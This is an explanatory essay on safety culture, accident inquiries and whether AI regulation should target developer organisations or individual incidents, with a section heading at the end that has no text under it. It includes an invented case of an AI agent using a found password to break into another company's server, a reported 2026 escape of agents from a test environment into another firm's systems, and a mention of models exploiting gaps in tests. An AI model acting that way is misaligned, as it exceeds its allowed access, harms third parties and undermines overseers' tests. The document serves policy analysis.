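# Safety culture and management commitment as targets of AI regulation

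## What do safety culture, management commitment and systemic deficiency mean?

Safety culture is the set of shared priorities, assumptions and habits that determine how much weight safety gets in an organisation's everyday decisions. The term comes from nuclear power and has spread to many other industries. In AI governance, it bears on what regulation should target. When an AI system does something dangerous, a government can respond to that event by finding the fault, making the company repair it and perhaps imposing a fine. Or it can act on the company itself, through its management, budgets, reporting lines and outside monitors, on the theory that how a company is run determines how many such events it has. The debate over these options draws on a handful of concepts that nuclear engineers and psychologists developed from 1986 onwards with reactors, ferries and chemical plants in mind.

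### A term from Chernobyl

In April 1986 a reactor at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in Soviet Ukraine exploded during a test. At a meeting in Vienna that August, Soviet experts put nearly all the blame on the plant's operators. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), a panel that advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), then wrote a summary report that gave the Soviet account a good deal of weight and coined the term "safety culture".

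The phrase became popular before its meaning was clear. In 1988 the group explained it with expressions such as "all pervading safety thinking", which no inspector could check for. In the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), a short report that specialists call INSAG-4 after its number in the series, the group sought a definition that people could use to judge a particular plant.

The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1993) revised the group's first report on the accident in light of new information. Some of the operators' supposed violations had broken no rule. The reactor's control rods also had a design flaw, so that inserting them to shut the reactor down could at first raise its power. Engineers at another Soviet plant, Ignalina, had discovered this in 1983, but nobody corrected it. The IAEA group still thought that the operators had acted badly, above all in changing the test procedure on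 the spot, but it now traced the accident to deficient safety culture throughout the Soviet organisations that designed, ran and regulated reactors.

### The definition, part by part

The IAEA group began its 1991 definition by describing safety culture as an "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals". The group meant structure as well as state of mind, so a reporting line or a staffing level is as much a part of safety culture as an engineer's caution. The definition covers both organisations and individuals because managers supply a framework of policies, resources and clear responsibilities, and staff respond to it, well or badly.

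This assembly has to ensure that safety issues receive attention "as an overriding priority". By "overriding", the group meant that a company's safety policy should make clear that safety takes precedence over production and project schedules when they conflict. The closing words, "the attention warranted by their significance", mean that attention must be proportionate, so a plant whose staff treated a dripping tap as seriously as a cracked coolant pipe would not meet the definition. The original wording covered only nuclear plants. The IAEA's 2016 version, which ICRPaedia's *Safety culture* (2019) reproduces, extends it to "protection and safety" in general.

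This definition is awkward in two ways. It leaves out results, so a company can go for years without an accident and still fail to meet it. That is sensible where disasters are rare, but it gives a regulator nothing obvious to count. It also describes only the good case, so a badly run plant has no safety culture, or a deficient one. The IAEA's *Key Practical Issues in Strengthening Safety Culture* (2002), by the same group, treats safety culture as one part of an organisation's general culture, "the way we do things around here". That suggests a more neutral sense, in which every company has some kind of safety culture, and this sense is more useful for comparing companies.

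INSAG, the IAEA group, expected managers to read its definition and reply that they already did all this. It answered that attitudes are intangible but have tangible effects, and it appended more than 140 numbered questions to help find those effects. They include whether maintenance staff can list recent violations of the plant's operating limits, and what fraction of a shift supervisor's time goes on administration. INSAG offered the questions as prompts for self-examination and warned against using them as a yes-or-no checklist.

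### Culture, climate and paperwork

Safety climate is narrower than safety culture. It is what staff say about safety in their organisation at a given time. Researchers usually measure it by survey, and it can change within a week. Staff may give glowing answers just after their company cancels a product launch over a safety worry, but probably won't if it has just dismissed a well-liked safety engineer. The underlying habits could be the same in both cases. A survey is evidence about culture, but people rarely report what they have stopped noticing. This is one reason the organisational psychologist Edgar Schein, quoted in nuclearsafety.info's *Nuclear Safety Culture*, advised investigators to look for inconsistencies between conduct and professed values.

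A safety management system consists of the written procedures, assigned duties, training plans and audit schedules by which a company says it will control its hazards. A company can have all of these without having a safety culture. The IAEA group found that many of the requirements of a safety culture seem to have existed in Soviet regulations before Chernobyl, but that nobody enforced them. In 2002 the group wrote that staff who see no point in a procedure begin to work around it, and once they are used to working around minor rules, they stop treating the vital ones as sacrosanct.

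Organisations still need the paperwork. The IAEA group described three stages that organisations tend to pass through. At first, safety means complying with outside rules; later, the company sets its own safety goals; at best, most of the staff take an active part in improving safety. The group insisted that a company cannot skip the compliance stage and must maintain the rules and the engineering after moving past it.

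### Active failures and latent conditions

The vocabulary for faults in how an organisation is run comes largely from the British psychologist James Reason. *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (Reason, 1990) examines several disasters, including Bhopal, Chernobyl and Zeebrugge, and distinguishes two ways in which people contribute to them.

An active failure is an error or violation with an immediate bad effect. The person who commits it is usually at the controls, such as a pilot, train driver or control-room operator. A latent failure, called a latent condition in later writing, is an earlier decision or action whose damage lies dormant until something triggers it. Designers, executives, regulators and maintenance staff are most likely to produce these. The active failure at Zeebrugge in 1987 was that the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left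 harbour with its bow doors open. Reason saw latent failures behind it, including an overworked and undermanned crew and strong pressure from management to keep to the timetable.

Reason described how senior executives' decisions can lead to accidents. Executives divide money, people and time between production and safety, and some of their decisions turn out to be wrong. Lower in the organisation, these decisions lead to thin staffing, poor training or bad scheduling. Workers are then rushed, tired or unaware of a hazard, which leads to unsafe acts. Most unsafe acts do no damage, but occasionally one coincides with gaps in all the remaining defences and causes an accident.

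The case for addressing underlying causes is that a single cause can have many different effects. In Reason's terms, poor training is a general *type* of failure, and the particular mistakes it causes are its *tokens*. Correcting the type may eliminate a whole class of mistakes. A company that works only on the tokens, which Reason called "tokenism", will prevent the last mistake from recurring but then face a different one.

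A systemic deficiency is a latent condition that makes many different incidents more likely because it is a lasting fault in how an organisation is run. The dangerous flaw in Chernobyl's control rods was a latent condition, but it was too specific to be a systemic deficiency. The systemic deficiency was that engineers could discover such a flaw at one plant without anyone fixing it or making sure that operators elsewhere knew. This was systemic because the same failure to pass on information would have held back news of any other flaw as well.

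Reason concluded that only about 8% of the 387 root causes behind 180 significant events reported in 1983 and 1984 had started with operators rather than upstream. He relied on an analysis by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, which had classified the causes. His figure matches the share that the institute attributed to failure to follow procedures (16% of the 52% it classed as human performance problems), so he apparently attributed operators' lack of knowledge to the organisation. Attributing every case of ignorance and miscommunication to operators instead would raise their share to only about a fifth.

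Reason himself pointed out the larger weakness. He called the terms "still unacceptably vague" and said the idea would fail if investigators could recognise latent failures only after an accident. This matters a great deal for regulation, because investigators looking back will nearly always find some neglected memo. Reason thought that local triggers are mostly unforeseeable, but that someone with enough access to the system and knowledge of it can assess latent failures beforehand.

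### What counts as commitment

Management commitment means that leaders act for safety in ways that set back other goals, for example by devoting money, authority and time to it. Statements are weak evidence of commitment. In 1991 INSAG, an IAEA group, called a company's statement of safety policy the "primary indication" of commitment at the top, but by 2002 it was writing that true commitment takes more than a policy statement and some speeches, since most people are "adept at spotting mismatches between fine words and reality".

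Even so, the 1991 report describes many practices that an outsider could check: the company has an internal safety unit that reports to senior management, bonuses do not depend on output alone, and the board discusses safety at its meetings. The appendix includes questions about what a company gives up for safety, such as how often production demands cut into scheduled training, whether anyone's attitude to safety has ever decided whether they became a manager, and how the standing of the executive in charge of safety compares with that of the other department heads.

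The cost matters because even managers who sincerely care about safety tend to favour production when the two conflict in the short term. Reason argued that spending on production brings fairly certain results quickly, while the feedback from safety spending is intermittent and often deceptive, at least until something goes badly wrong. He also cited a 1983 study of otherwise similar companies, in which top management's concern for safety distinguished the safe firms from the unsafe ones better than any other factor. This is a correlation, though, and a good safety record may also make it easier for managers to look concerned.

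### Four ways to regulate a risk

The 2002 report states that safety culture "cannot be directly regulated", so a regulator has to address it indirectly. There are four broad forms of regulation, and real regimes mix them.

A rule that **prescribes measures** names the precaution to take. For example, it might require every security test of an AI agent to run on computers with no internet connection. An inspector can check compliance quickly, but the rule covers only the hazards its drafters thought of.

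A regulator can prescribe results by setting a limit and letting the company choose how to stay under it. According to *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024), reactor designs in the United States must show that core damage is expected less than once in 10,000 years. The paper proposes the same approach for advanced AI, with an illustrative ceiling of 1 in 100,000 for the risk of a major security threat from AI-enabled biological weapons. No one yet knows how to make valid, reliable and comprehensive tests of AI models (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025, *International Agreements on AI Safety*), so it is hard to see how a company could prove that its risk was under such a ceiling, or a regulator that it was over. Wasil and colleagues would accept evidence about the organisation, including its safety culture, alongside the technical evidence.

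Management-based regulation requires a company to plan, run and document its own risk management, but does not prescribe technical measures or results. This approach uses the company's knowledge of its own hazards. It also makes it easy to comply only symbolically, by adopting offices, policies and paperwork without changing decisions.

**Imposing liability** means that the law requires nothing specific in advance, but the company pays if it causes harm. This works only if a victim can prove what caused the damage and the company has enough money to cover it.

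In AI policy, the companies in question are mostly frontier AI developers, which build general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable level. The main safety document they write is the safety framework, a published policy on which risks the developer tests for and what it does when a model reaches a danger threshold. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, both from 2023, are early examples. As with other written procedures, a developer may not follow its safety framework in practice.

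### One incident, two inquiries

An invented case shows what difference the target of regulation makes. A frontier AI developer is testing how well an AI agent (a model that can run commands and use other software over many steps without a person approving each one) finds security flaws in a practice network. On a Saturday, the agent finds a password in an old configuration file. It tries the password, gets into another company's storage server, opens a few files, and returns to its task. An engineer sees this in the logs on Monday. This is a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not.

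A regulator whose target is the incident would ask:

- What did the agent do, in what order, and which files did it open?
- Who left the password there, and why could the practice network reach the outside world at all?
- Has the developer closed the connection and told the server's owner?
- Would the agent do the same again under the same conditions?

The developer can answer most of this from its logs within days. The regulator orders the repairs, considers a penalty and closes the file.

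A regulator whose target is the organisation needs those answers too, but treats the event as a sample of how the company works. The Institute of Medicine's *To Err Is Human* (2000) describes accidents in hospitals in this spirit, as "a form of information about a system". The further questions might be:

- Who let the test run unattended over a weekend, and what did that person know about the open connection?
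- Had anybody reported the connection before? What became of the report?
- How many other tests have skipped security review this year, and how many did last year?
- Who had the authority to stop the test, and has anyone at the company ever used that authority?
- When the number of tests went up, did the security team get more people?
- When did the board hear about the incident, and from whom?

Logs won't settle these. The regulator needs budgets, old messages and interviews with staff, which is the access that Reason had in mind.

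Suppose it learns that two engineers reported the open connection in the spring. Security review was taking three weeks, so team leaders with launch dates to meet had begun to waive it, at first only for small tests. By the autumn they were waiving it for almost everything. This is normalisation of deviance, the gradual acceptance of a departure from safe practice because nothing has yet gone wrong. The systemic deficiency is the routine waiver and the understaffed review that led to it. A new password would fix neither, and the next incident could instead be the theft of a model or the release of one that nobody had tested properly.

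Alternatively, the review may have been well staffed and thorough, nobody may have raised a warning, and the agent may have found a route that no competent reviewer would have guessed. In that case there is no systemic deficiency to correct, and an order to overhaul the company's management would produce little besides documents. Regulators who expect an organisational cause tend to find one, and those who expect a stray password will stop looking once they find it. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* says that the assumptions in an investigator's model of accidents shape how the analysis is done, and through that its result.

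## Why do accident investigations end up blaming organisations?

An inquiry into a large accident usually starts with a part that failed. It turns to the organisation when investigators find that people there already knew about the weakness and carried on, because technical analysis can't explain why they did. Inquiries into accidents involving two space shuttles, a refinery and an airliner all followed this pattern. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that AI developers now have the traits that such inquiries uncover. Their argument depends on whether those traits cause accidents or would be found in any large company examined as closely.

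### Challenger

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven astronauts. The presidential commission that investigated the accident, known as the Rogers Commission, traced the physical cause to the failure of the rubber O-rings that sealed a joint in one of the booster rockets. The joint was at about 31°F (−1°C), and cold rubber is stiff and slow to close a gap.

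The Rogers Commission then asked why NASA, the US space agency, had launched in such cold weather. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against flying with O-rings colder than 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. A manager at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which ran the booster project, said he was appalled by the advice. Thiokol's managers took a half-hour break to confer, during which a senior executive told Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". They then recommended launch, although two of their engineers had argued against it to the end. Lund later testified that Thiokol had always had to show Marshall that it was ready to fly, but that evening it was trying to prove that it wasn't. The commission found that the officials who gave the final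 approval never heard about the argument.

The trouble with the joint began long before that evening. The designers had not expected hot gas to touch the O-rings. Marshall engineers objected to the design in memos in 1978 and 1979, and the earlier memo warned of "catastrophic failure". The second shuttle flight, in 1981, came back with 0.053 inches burned off an O-ring. NASA and Thiokol neither grounded the shuttle nor redesigned the joint. Eventually they worked out how much burning they could accept. They calculated that a ring would lose at most 0.090 inches, and a ring missing 0.095 inches had still sealed in a laboratory test. Then in April 1985 an O-ring in a related joint lost 0.171 inches and apparently never sealed. Marshall imposed a formal constraint on launches, but its booster manager waived it for each of the next six flights. That December Thiokol asked NASA to mark the problem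 as closed, though nobody had fixed it. The request had begun with a letter from one Thiokol manager, Brian Russell, to another, and Russell told the Rogers Commission that he wrote it because he was asked to.

Finally, the commission examined NASA's safety staff, whose job was to catch this. Witnesses had testified for many hours without mentioning them, and nobody had thought to invite them to the teleconference on the eve of the launch. The chief engineer at headquarters, who was responsible for safety, had a staff of 20. One of them spent a quarter of the working week on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth. The main booster joints had shown O-ring trouble on one of the first nine flights and on more than half of the flights after that, but the Rogers Commission found that the safety organisation never analysed the trend.

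In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), which introduced the idea of normalisation of deviance, the sociologist Diane Vaughan re-examined the records and disagreed with the commission mainly about what the managers had been thinking. According to *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of Marshall, the commission held that the managers knew or should have known that the joints were dangerous, and failed to tell their superiors. Vaughan found that they were competent people who followed their procedures and sincerely believed that the launch was safe. Each time a flight survived some damage, they came to accept that much damage as normal for the next.

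Who was right matters to a regulator because fines don't affect everyone equally. They can deter a manager who weighs the gain from breaking a safety rule against the likely penalty, whom sociologists call an "amoral calculator". They do much less to deter people who don't know they are deviating from anything. The record supports Vaughan's account of the slow drift, but perhaps not her account of the last evening, when, according to the commission, Thiokol's managers reversed their position to accommodate a major customer.

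### Columbia

In February 2003 the shuttle *Columbia* broke up on re-entry, again killing seven people. Insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank during launch and damaged the left wing. Foam had struck shuttles before, and NASA had got used to it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (CAIB) concluded that NASA's culture and structure "had as much to do with this accident" as the foam. It found that the agency had relied on past success instead of running tests, that safety information had not got through, and that an informal chain of command had made decisions outside the agency's rules. In a passage that the Center for Public Integrity quotes, the board said that the schedule pressure, silent safety programme and inadequate concern about deviations that preceded *Challenger* had all returned by the eve of the *Columbia* accident.

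Of the four cases, Columbia best supports the idea of a systemic deficiency. The hardware that failed was different from Challenger's and most of the managers had changed, yet NASA had again convinced itself that a defect was acceptable. In James Reason's terms, NASA had fixed the "token", the specific failure behind the earlier accident, but not the "type", the organisational weakness that produced it.

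The Columbia board's report is weaker as independent support for Vaughan because she largely wrote its chapter on this history, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, a NASA history volume. The board was also already looking for organisational causes. According to the executive summary published by Spaceflight Now, it decided early on that the accident was probably not a random event and widened its mandate at the outset to cover such causes. NASA also flew 87 missions between the Challenger and Columbia accidents without losing a crew.

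### Texas City and the 737 MAX

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a tower with flammable liquid while restarting a unit after maintenance. The liquid escaped through a stack that was open to the air and formed a vapour cloud, which exploded, killing fifteen people and injuring about 180. The US Chemical Safety Board investigated and found faulty instruments and tired operators. It also found that operators had overfilled the tower during many earlier start-ups, and that BP had cut budgets at the ageing plant.

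The board had meanwhile urged BP to set up an independent panel on safety at all five of its US refineries. The panel, chaired by former secretary of state James Baker, reported in January 2007. Its best-known finding was that BP had taken its improving personal-injury rate as a sign that its process safety was acceptable. An injury rate mostly counts falls, cuts and sprains, and it improves when workers take precautions such as holding the handrail. Process safety means keeping dangerous substances inside the pipes. Major releases are so rare that a plant can go for years without one while its alarms deteriorate. NASA's managers had misread evidence about the right hazard, whereas BP's executives were tracking a different hazard, on which the company really was doing well.

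Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because of a faulty sensor. Drawing on the congressional investigation and other published accounts, Barkett and colleagues trace the crashes to a business decision. After Airbus announced a more efficient rival, Boeing chose to put larger engines on the existing 737, partly to spare airlines the cost of simulator training. The engines changed how the aircraft handled, and Boeing added MCAS to compensate. During development, Boeing gave the software more authority and let it depend on a single sensor, judging each change acceptable as it was made. It also assured regulators that the system had worked well on a military tanker, although the two aircraft differed in important ways (Kroll, Smart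 and colleagues, 2026, *Unsafe at any AUC*).

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, had authorised Boeing employees to do much of the safety analysis on its behalf. Such delegation is sensible because the manufacturer's engineers know the design best, but their employer also needs the certificate. The congressional investigators found that when the FAA's own engineers raised concerns, FAA managers overruled them. Delegation can't be the whole explanation, because the FAA had used it for decades while flying became much safer. The FAA tightened its oversight of Boeing again in 2024, after a panel blew out of another 737 MAX in flight.

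### The same diagnosis for AI developers

Barkett and colleagues use *Challenger*, the 737 MAX and the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant to illustrate four mechanisms by which organisations drift towards failure. They find all four at frontier AI developers, though the quality of their evidence varies widely.

Production pressure makes safety work look like delay, and eventually anyone who wants to wait has to prove that going ahead is dangerous. Barkett and colleagues argue that this reversal of the burden of proof has already happened in AI, as it did at NASA, because a handful of laboratories are racing one another while the United States races China. The race is real, but as evidence of the reversal they cite a 2014 book, a 2016 mathematical model of an AI race, a 2018 paper on race rhetoric and a 2025 paper on cooperation between laboratories. They give no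 evidence about a particular AI model release comparable to Lund's testimony about a particular meeting in the NASA case.

False assurance from prior success means treating the absence of disaster as proof of safety. In AI, the argument goes, each model that passes its tests and causes no catastrophe makes it harder to demand stricter tests of a more capable one. Barkett and colleagues add that the danger is no longer hypothetical, because in July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. The escape shows that containment failed. It would also be evidence of false assurance if staff had seen smaller escapes beforehand and stopped worrying about them, which is what made the burned O-rings such strong evidence.

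Structural secrecy is Vaughan's term for how hierarchy and the division of labour keep safety information from decision-makers without anybody hiding it. The main evidence for it in AI companies is a series of public resignations by safety researchers, some of whom said that their companies put products first. People who resign in protest are not a random sample of staff, though those who stay have their own reasons to keep quiet. The resignations also fit structural secrecy badly. Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024, had been an executive there as well as its head of alignment (the work of making AI systems act as intended), so it is hard to believe that its leaders had never heard his views. By contrast, NASA's senior officials in 1986 had not heard from Thiokol's engineers. If OpenAI's leaders listened to Leike and decided otherwise, the problem was a lack of management commitment, and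 better reporting lines would not have helped.

The evidence is strongest for what Barkett and colleagues call the erosion of independent oversight. Developers write their own safety frameworks, run most of the tests and decide whether they have passed, and the expertise needed to check them accumulates inside the same companies. But "erosion" is an odd word for this, because AI developers never had a regulator like the FAA, with independence to lose, and the paper itself describes AI governance as embryonic. These facts show an absence of oversight, which may well be worse, and a government would have to build something new to fix it.

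The paper acknowledges most of these limits. It concedes that it has no conclusive evidence, that AI developers are much more aware of these risks than NASA or Boeing was, and that departures and rewritten safety frameworks could equally come from companies that are learning. It suggests checking what prompts the changes to a company's safety framework. If the company is learning, they should follow new findings about safety, and if deviance is becoming normal, they should follow competitive events such as a rival's release. The paper doesn't carry out this test. Until someone does, it gives regulators a good reason to look inside AI developers, but less reason to assume they know what they will find.

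### Failures without a comparison group

On the evening before the *Challenger* launch, managers compared the temperatures of only those earlier flights with O-ring damage. These ranged from 53°F to 75°F with no obvious pattern, so temperature didn't seem to matter. When the Rogers Commission included the flights without damage, it found that O-rings had been damaged on 3 of the 20 flights at 66°F or above and on all 4 flights at 63°F or below.

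Accident inquiries make the managers' mistake at the level of whole organisations. They examine organisations that have had a disaster, find deadline pressure and frustrated engineers, and do not count the organisations that have both but no disaster. If engineers at 95 out of 100 refineries would complain about deadlines, an investigator learns almost nothing from hearing the complaint at the one that exploded. Barkett and colleagues concede that their cases show how the mechanisms work, but not how often they end in failure. They also cite a 2023 review of 33 studies, which found normalisation of deviance in every industry it covered. The mechanism may be very general, but it may also be that researchers who look for it always find it, in which case its presence can't distinguish dangerous companies from ordinary ones.

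The Baker Panel did better, because it visited four refineries that had not exploded as well as the one at Texas City. It found significant process-safety problems at all five. Outsiders could therefore find the faults at sites that had not had a disaster, but four of the five sites with those faults had suffered nothing like the Texas City explosion.

Both facts make sense if a systemic deficiency only makes disaster more likely. Suppose it increases a plant's yearly chance of disaster from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. Most deficient plants would run for decades without one, and their managers would feel vindicated. Correcting the deficiency would prevent nine in ten of the disasters at deficient plants, but neither the managers nor the regulator could tell from one plant's accident record whether the correction had worked.

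Hindsight adds a separate distortion. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff told some people how an obscure historical conflict had ended. They judged that ending more likely than people who had not been told did, even when he asked them to answer as though they didn't know. After the *Challenger* accident, Marshall's head of quality assurance said of the O-ring data that it "just jumps off the page", but the data had not stood out that way beforehand. When NASA asked the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly to quantify his fears, he said he couldn't, and someone pointed out that soot had also got past a seal on a flight at 75°F. A senior official who had approved flying without a reliable backup seal recalled that the booster had seemed "one of the least worrisome things" in the programme.

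Documents written before an accident are the best protection against hindsight bias, and the Rogers Commission had many. In July 1985, Boisjoly wrote to his vice president that a failed joint could kill people, and that they might lose a flight unless the company acted at once. Hindsight may still exaggerate how much this memo should have stood out at the time. That depends on how many equally alarming memos were written about parts that never failed, which is hard to know because nobody holds inquiries into those parts.

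### Can good management be enough?

All four inquiries blamed organisations on the assumption that better-run ones would have avoided the accident. The sociologist Charles Perrow denied that this holds for every technology. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after Three Mile Island, he argued that in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled, small faults will eventually combine into an accident, however conscientious the staff. Interactive complexity means that parts affect one another in ways the designers didn't plan and the operators can't see, and tight coupling means that one event sets off the next before anyone can step in. Extra safety devices may make things worse by adding complexity. Perrow wanted designers to simplify these systems or loosen the coupling, and he thought society should give up a few of them, including nuclear power.

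*Challenger* was lost because one part with a documented weakness failed, so it was not a normal accident in this sense. Kroll and colleagues argue that most famous disasters likewise involved known hazards that nobody acted on. If so, Perrow's theory applies to fewer accidents than its reputation suggests, and management matters more.

From the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and others at Berkeley studied organisations that handle complex and dangerous technology with remarkably few serious accidents, including US aircraft carriers and air traffic control. Leaders of these "high-reliability organisations" put safety first. The organisations duplicated important checks, trained constantly and gave junior people real authority. On a carrier, even a low-ranking sailor can halt flight operations. This research has the opposite selection problem to accident investigations,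 because the researchers picked organisations that had succeeded. Carriers also don't face commercial pressure to release a product before a competitor does.

The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He studied the US military's handling of nuclear weapons, which ought to have favoured the high-reliability school, as there had never been an accidental nuclear detonation. He found a long series of close calls in the records. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and raised the sabotage alarm. The alarm was wrongly wired at an airfield in Wisconsin, where it sounded as an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

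A safety device had nearly caused the disaster, much as Perrow would have expected. Sagan concluded that the evidence favoured Perrow on the whole. He added that units played down close calls to protect their reputations, so the organisation learned less from them than it could have. A defender of the high-reliability view can reply that no weapon ever went off by accident, and that the officer with the car was part of the system too. The record does not settle that dispute, which depends on whether a near miss counts as a failure or a success.

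The two theories lead to different demands on AI developers. On the high-reliability view, a regulator should press for leaders who put safety first and staff with the authority to stop a test. If Perrow is right, those demands are worth making but not enough, and the regulator also has to ask what an AI agent is connected to and whether it acts too fast for anyone to intervene.

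## Should regulation target the organisation or the incident?

Regulators who target incidents act on events that have already happened, while those who target the organisation act on a prediction that a badly run company will have more incidents, or worse ones, than a well-run company. Governments usually have a stronger case for acting on facts than on predictions. The main reason to accept a prediction here is that the worst AI accidents would be rare and irreversible, so a company could have an excellent record until the disaster happened.

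### What a clean record can prove

Suppose a frontier AI developer has deployed 20 models and none has caused a catastrophe. If each deployment independently has the same probability *p* of causing one, the chance that all 20 are safe is (1 − *p*)^20. The 95% upper bound on the risk is the value of *p* at which this chance is only 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 14%. By the usual statistical standard, the record therefore rules out only risks above about 14% per deployment. Lowering the bound to 1 in 1,000 would take nearly 3,000 deployments without a catastrophe.

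This is a bound, not an estimate, so the true risk may be tiny. The developer may have other evidence that it is. But the record alone can't show this, and it is probably weaker evidence than the calculation suggests, because growing capability breaks both assumptions.

The assumption of constant risk is doubtful because each new model is usually more capable than the last, which makes the early deployments poor evidence about the latest one. If the risk grew by a fifth with each deployment, the same clean record would be compatible with a risk of up to 44% at the twentieth. Safety techniques improve too, so the risk might be falling, but the record can't show that either. The deployments also may not be independent, because one developer's models share engineers, training methods and tests, and may therefore share a flaw. For example, a tendency to exploit gaps in a test environment might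 do no harm until models became skilled enough to get through those gaps, and then it would affect all of them at once. In the extreme case, where either all 20 deployments have an incident or none does, they amount to a single trial, and the upper bound on the risk is 95%.

The argument for targeting organisations is that catastrophes are too rare and too harmful to learn from, so a regulator needs evidence before one happens, and the way a company is run provides it. The last step is weak because if there have been too few AI catastrophes to estimate the risk, there have also been too few to check which features of a company predict them. That evidence has to come from other industries, where accident inquiries rarely had a comparison group.

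A regulator could also assess risk before an incident by testing the models instead of examining the management. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, recommends that policymakers draw on simulations, adversarial testing and historical comparisons as well as observed harms. A regulator could also count near misses, which are much more common than catastrophes, but this helps only if the two have the same causes. BP's executives, for example, learned little about the risk of explosions from a falling injury rate.

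### Regulating companies instead of models

A government that wants to regulate AI developers has to say which ones. The best-known American attempt, California's SB 1047, would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. A later version added the requirement that this computing cost at least $100 million. The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024. That month OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering and does better the longer it runs. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at mathematics and coding, but its training almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold.

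Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that thresholds based on models date quickly. Training computation was always a proxy for danger, and it became a worse one once developers found another route to capability. It is also hard to define. A legislature would have to decide whether to count the computation used by other models to generate training text, and the computation used in training runs that crash and restart. If one model discovers a more efficient design for the next, the legislature would also have to decide whether the new model inherits the old one's legal status. States could answer these questions differently, and companies would have a reason to stay just under the threshold. Making dangerous behaviour the trigger might avoid these problems, but a developer could then escape regulation by not looking for it.

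Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that some risks are not properties of a model. A foreign government might steal an algorithmic secret and use it to build a powerful system. An employee might sabotage the company's safety systems, or executives might quietly abolish an internal check meant to prevent such things. A rule about models covers none of these risks, and it does not easily cover the risks of combining models. In their example, a developer has a highly capable agent that lacks dangerous biological data and a much weaker model that has the data. Each might pass its own tests, but letting them work together would be dangerous.

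They therefore favour entity-based regulation, in which the rules apply to a company because of its own features rather than those of a particular model or use. Their illustrative trigger covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. They compare AI developers with banks, where a failure in procedures can make a safe financial product dangerous overnight. A drug that has left the factory doesn't usually become riskier because of something its maker does later. The United States accordingly regulates many financial firms as firms, but approves drugs one at a time.

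Making the company rather than the model the trigger for regulation also simplifies the rules. A law that requires a safety disclosure for every "new model" must define when an adjusted model counts as new. A law aimed at the company can instead require it to report regularly on any dangerous capability it has found in any of its systems, and to report major decisions as it makes them.

One objection is that a developer could split its research among several subsidiaries, each spending less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already have ways to treat companies under common control as one, and that with so few companies at the frontier, such a split would be obvious. They take more seriously the objection that dangerous capabilities may spread to companies far below the threshold. In that case, they say, entity-based regulation would still be necessary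 but no longer sufficient, and they admit they have no very good answer for everyone else. Spending is also a proxy. A developer that learned to build frontier models cheaply would fall below the threshold, and rising costs would bring in companies well behind the frontier. These problems leave a more modest claim, that legislators can keep track of a few large companies' budgets more easily than of how those companies train their models.

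This argument concerns which companies the law should cover, so it doesn't yet show that the law should address safety culture or management. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open what the law should require of those companies. They say that some transparency requirements seem warranted, but beyond that they only list possibilities, from a chief risk officer who reports to the board to the constant inspection that nuclear plants undergo.

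### Making companies manage their own risks

In *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025), Coglianese and Crum prefer management-based regulation to fixed technical rules. They compare a fixed rule to a roadside guardrail, which works only if the regulator knows where the road goes, and argue that AI has too many uses and changes too fast for that. Their example is a ban on using race as an input to an AI system. The system may still learn to discriminate through postcodes, and the ban may prevent its developer from checking whether it does.

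Under a management-based rule, the developer would have to list the ways its system could fail and the harm that might follow, adopt procedures against them, test whether the procedures work, and revise the plan as it learns more. The law might also require particular practices, such as having staff attack the system to find its weaknesses. Regulators or outside auditors could read the plan and its supporting records.

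Coglianese and Crum illustrate what such review could achieve with the case of a self-driving test car that killed a woman crossing a dark road in Arizona in 2018. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but failed to classify her correctly. They suggest that an outside reviewer of the company's plan might have asked for more testing at night. This is possible, but the suggestion is easy to make in hindsight, and the reviewer would have had many other conditions to consider.

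Coglianese and Crum set several conditions for management-based regulation to work. The legislature has to decide which systems are dangerous enough to justify the burden, and they propose starting by asking what is the worst that could happen. The requirements should grow with the potential harm and with a record of trouble. Above all, someone outside the company has to keep checking. They cite studies in which management-based rules reduced pollution and food poisoning, but warn that without continuing oversight companies may "go through the motions", producing the required analyses as a formality. An auditor also has little to audit without information about how the developer trained the system and how it operates.

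The last condition is the hardest to meet. A developer that knows far more than the regulator can write a better plan than the regulator could, which makes the approach attractive, but it can also write a bad plan that the regulator can't recognise as bad. Management-based regulation works best when the company shares the regulator's goals but might overlook something. It is much less effective against a company that understands a hazard and has decided to accept it.

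### The case for acting on harm

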